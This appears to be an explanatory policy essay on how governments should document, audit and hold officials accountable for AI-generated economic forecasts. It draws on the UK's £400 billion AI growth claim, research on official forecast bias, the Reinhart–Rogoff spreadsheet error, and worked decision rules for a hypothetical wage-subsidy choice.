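Officials who weigh a forecast carefully can still go wrong if whoever produced it has a stake in the answer. In January 2025, the British government stated in its AI Opportunities Action Plan that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. When an opposition MP asked for the evidence, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. In his answer of 26 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), he gave the government's own estimate as £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion, and called these numbers "hugely uncertain". He did not withdraw the £400 billion figure (Stan, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, 2026).

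### Who produces the number

Public First's *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023) states that Google supplied no extra data and does not endorse the estimates. But the same document includes Google's requests to the government, such as more public research funding and more computing capacity, and Google later used the £400 billion figure in its own policy agenda, *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*. The figure also changed as others repeated it. Public First wrote "over £400 billion", and Google's announcement added "under the right conditions". By November 2025, the government agency Skills England was giving it as "up to £400 billion" in *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025).

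Public First had a large language model judge, for each of 17,000 work tasks, how likely AI was to cut the time needed by at least half. Its methodology section doesn't name the model or include the prompts. This doesn't show that Public First's figure is wrong, but it means outsiders can't check it properly.

Outsiders can recompute the government's figure from *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer for a training programme. The medium scenario takes an OECD estimate that AI could raise productivity by 10.1% by 2034. It assumes that the share of firms using AI grows at a constant rate from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. That share would be 19.2% in 2030, or 41% of its final level, so the gain is

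10.1% × 41% × £2,840 billion ≈ £117 billion.

Because the government published its equations, anyone can also change an assumption and see the effect. If the share grew in a straight line instead, it would reach 30.2% in 2030 and the gain would be about £185 billion, well above the top of the government's range. The range is therefore too narrow. Comparing the two headline figures also requires care, because Public First estimated "value" created by 2030, while the government estimated extra output in that one year.

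AI companies continue to supply growth forecasts. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recent scenarios range from 2.4% to 15.4% a year. Publishing such a wide range is more candid than publishing a single number, but a minister could still quote only the highest figure.

### Governments are interested parties too

The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts in 33 countries with what happened. His NBER paper *Over-Optimism in Official Budget Agencies' Forecasts* (2011) gives the average errors.

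| Forecast horizon | Budget balance too optimistic by (% of GDP) | Growth too optimistic by (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The bias was larger in booms and in countries with a budget rule, such as the euro area's 3% limit on deficits. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* reports that every year until the crisis of 2010, most euro governments with deficits above the limit forecast that they would soon be below it. Governments found it easier to change the forecast than the budget. The invented ministry would create the same temptation if it required a forecast of at least 30,000 jobs before any subsidy could go ahead, because staff could reword the prompt until the system gave 30,000.

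Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and its Implications*, describes a possible solution from Chile. Since 2000, independent panels of experts have estimated the long-run trends behind its budget, and its official forecasts have not been too optimistic, even in booms. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) provides broader evidence from 55 European and Latin American countries that set up independent fiscal bodies at different times or not at all. After a country set one up, its growth forecasts improved within two years and its revenue and spending forecasts after four or five. This is stronger than the "tentative" association that Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) found in *Independent Fiscal Councils*. However, a government that creates such a body may already have decided to forecast more carefully.

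A formally independent forecaster can still be biased if it relies on the government for information. *Fiscal forecast errors* (Merola and Pérez, 2013) found that the European Commission's and OECD's deficit forecasts shared some of the governments' bias, perhaps because their staff had relied on government forecasts for inside information. A fiscal body that only received the ministry's AI output would have the same problem. The body should commission the subsidy forecast itself, write the prompts and run the model.

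### What the working file revealed

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009, while those with less debt had grown by about 3% to 4%. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed, called their finding "conclusive".

Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, couldn't reproduce the result from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website. They asked for the working spreadsheet, received it on 4 April 2013 and posted a critique eleven days later. They had found three main problems:

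- A formula stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The data left out the late 1940s for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which had high debt at the time and mostly grew quickly.
- Each country had equal weight, so New Zealand's one remaining year of high debt, when output fell by 7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years.

| Problems left in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
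|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weights only | 1.9% |
| Missing years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

A copying error accounts for the last 0.1 points. The famous formula error made little difference by itself. The missing years and equal weights caused most of the discrepancy, but only in combination, so an auditor who tested each choice separately would have concluded that none of them mattered much.

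Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error in *Errata* (2013). With further corrections, their average rose to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical series they used for New Zealand. In *Responding to Our Critics*, they defended the equal weights. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they denied that the error affected their central message, which they said was that median growth was about one percentage point lower above 90%.

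They have a point, because even in Herndon and colleagues' corrected figures, average growth is one percentage point lower when debt is above 90% of GDP than when it is between 60% and 90%. But the correction removed the collapse in average growth at 90%, which was the most alarming part of the study. Neither version shows that debt slows growth, since recessions also raise debt.

### What to disclose

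For an AI forecast, the equivalent of the spreadsheet is a file that would let a stranger repeat the work. It should contain:

- the exact model version, its settings and the date of each run;
- every prompt, including any hidden instructions from the supplier, and every document or search result that the model received;
- the economic data as they stood that day;
- all the runs, including the ones that nobody used;
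- any changes that officials made by hand.

The discarded runs matter because staff could keep only the forecast they wanted. If the system's forecasts for subsidy A have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest of 20 runs will be about 0.75 points above the average, a difference of 30,000 jobs for the ministry.

The ministry should also record the forecast before the minister decides. It can do this without revealing the forecast by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single digit in the file would change the hash, so anyone can check that the file is the original once it is released. The file must include a long random string, or outsiders could calculate the hash of every plausible forecast and see which matched. The ministry could still publish hashes of five different forecasts and later reveal only the best, so the fiscal body should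 number the forecasts as they arrive and eventually publish them all.

### Reasons for secrecy

Ministries have good reasons to withhold some information about their forecasts. An inflation forecast can move markets, tax records are private, and suppliers could train their models on published test questions. If employers knew that a forecast of high unemployment would trigger a larger subsidy, they might hold back vacancies to get it. Officials may also stop writing down their doubts if they expect newspapers to publish them.

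Most of these reasons justify delaying publication or limiting access, but none justifies keeping no file. Herndon and colleagues needed only one copy of an unpublished spreadsheet. An auditor can examine tax data in a secure office. The ministry can release a market-sensitive forecast after the decision, and test questions after it has retired them. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason, because the ministry can require the supplier to disclose the prompts as a condition of the contract. If the supplier won't reveal what was in the training data, the auditor should ignore the supplier's backtests and count only live forecasts.

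### What the law requires

Existing rules mainly cover AI that affects individuals and forecasts that governments publish. An AI forecast that a ministry uses internally to choose between two subsidies can fall outside both categories.

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses, such as assessing whether a person is eligible for public benefits. Forecasting a subsidy's effect on national employment isn't on the list. Directive 2011/85/EU on budgets, amended in 2024, requires governments to publish the forecasts behind their budgets, along with the methods and main assumptions, and to evaluate the forecasts afterwards. It doesn't require them to publish prompts or discarded runs, and the ministry may have chosen subsidy A long before it appears in a budget.

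In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. This could include the subsidy system. But the standard is government policy, not statute, and it allows exemptions. The description it requires of a tool also wouldn't be enough to repeat a forecast. The Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal duty to assess the accuracy of its own forecasts, but not those of a ministry.

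American rules come closest to applying the lesson of the debt study. Under federal information-quality guidelines from 2002, agencies that publish influential statistics or analysis should disclose enough about their data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results. The guidelines make exceptions for privacy and trade secrets, and don't apply to forecasts that an agency does not publish. A White House memorandum of April 2025 added requirements for testing and human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights or safety. An agency could argue that a forecast falls outside this definition because it was only one input among several.

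### Who answers for the forecast

These gaps matter most at central banks, which have wide discretion and have to justify it in public. The ECB says humans must stay firmly in control. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, replies that this resolves little, because a system that shapes which risks staff notice has influenced the decision before policymakers meet. She argues that a bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone overruled it and who took responsibility for using it. She doesn't think every model has to be public.

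Central banks have long relied on evidence that is hard to reconstruct. Bank of England staff made the hand adjustments that Bernanke criticised, for example, and the committee still answered for its interest rates. AI did not create this problem, but the precedent is a poor reason to let it grow, especially as software can log its own runs with less effort than economists need to document their judgements.

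How much a central bank records should depend on how it uses the system. The ECB's staff compare their projection with the range from one inflation model, so the model's influence is fairly easy to trace. But if a chatbot chose which of 200 reports to summarise for policymakers, they might never learn what it had left out. In the ministry, a named official should sign for each forecast. She needs the time, skill and authority to reject it, because otherwise she would be blamed for forecasts she couldn't properly check or stop.

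### Deciding when the forecast fails its tests

The minister may have to act even if the forecast has failed its tests or nobody has been able to test it. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) recommends exploring several possible futures instead of relying on one prediction, then monitoring the results and adjusting. The ministry could start by comparing the subsidies under three models. The figures in this example are invented.

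| Model | Jobs from A | Jobs from B |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | 40,000 | 24,000 |
| Employers claim A mostly for people they would have hired anyway | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| A mostly brings forward hiring from next year | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Subsidy B does tolerably under all three, and its worst result is 16,000 jobs, compared with 4,000 for A. But a minister could instead try to limit regret, meaning the number of jobs lost by choosing the wrong subsidy. Choosing A would lose at most 12,000 jobs and choosing B at most 16,000, so A is better by this rule. Both rules are reasonable, so the ministry should pick one before it sees the figures.

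It can also calculate how far it would have to trust the AI system to prefer A. If the system gets a weight of w and the other two models share the rest equally, A creates more jobs on average when

40w + 7(1 − w) > 24w + 18(1 − w),

which means when w is above 41%. The minister then has to decide whether the system's record justifies that much weight, which is easier to argue about than whether to "trust AI".

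A reversible step, such as a trial, may be better than either subsidy. If the three models are equally likely, paying B nationwide creates 20,000 jobs on average. A ministry that knew which model was right would pay A if it was the first and B otherwise, creating about 25,300 jobs on average. A trial that revealed the right model would add up to about 5,300 jobs, less any jobs lost through the delay. Expiry dates and contracts that are cheap to end also make mistakes easier to correct, but the forecast must then account for the expiry date.

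Before the trial starts, the ministry should announce the result that would end subsidy A. Suppose that it pays A in 50 districts, B in 50 and neither in 50, and that adjusting for earlier employment brings the standard error to 0.2 points, as in the pilot calculation. It could commit to ending A if the estimated effect is below 0.5 points. If A adds 1.0 point, this rule would wrongly end it less than 1% of the time. If A adds only 0.25 points, the ministry would keep it about 11% of the time. A minister may still want to keep a popular subsidy that fails the test, so the law could make A expire unless parliament votes to renew it.

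### An assessment of the wage-subsidy forecast

An auditor's page for the minister might look like this, with invented test results.

**Forecast:** subsidy A adds 40,000 jobs and subsidy B adds 24,000.

| Question | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier have a stake? | Yes, it would sell the software for running A | The fiscal body reran the forecast and got the same result |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Yes, from the prompts and all 50 runs, but the training data are secret | Ignore the supplier's backtests |
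| Does it forecast employment well? | Over 12 live quarters, its errors were 20% smaller than a naive forecast's and about the same as the staff's | Use it for next quarter's employment rate |
| Does it favour the minister's choice? | No, the gap between A and B stayed the same whichever he was said to prefer | No adjustment |
| Does the forecast change hiring? | Employers who saw it early posted 3% fewer vacancies | Keep it sealed until the subsidy starts |
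| Has it seen similar policies? | No, every subsidy in its data was permanent, and A lasts a year | Treat the forecast for A as an extrapolation |
| Has it predicted the effects of subsidies? | In four recent trials its average error was 0.5 points | The 0.4-point gap between A and B is too small to rely on |

This model has a weight of one-third, the same as each of the other two. This is a judgement, but anyone who wants a weight above 41%, where A becomes the better choice, should say which finding supports it. At one-third, A creates 18,000 jobs on average and B creates 20,000, which is too close to justify paying either nationwide.

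The forecast may be used to choose which version of A to include in the 150-district trial. The minister should not put the figure of 40,000 jobs in a budget or a speech.

**Valid until:** the trial reports or the supplier replaces the model, whichever comes first.
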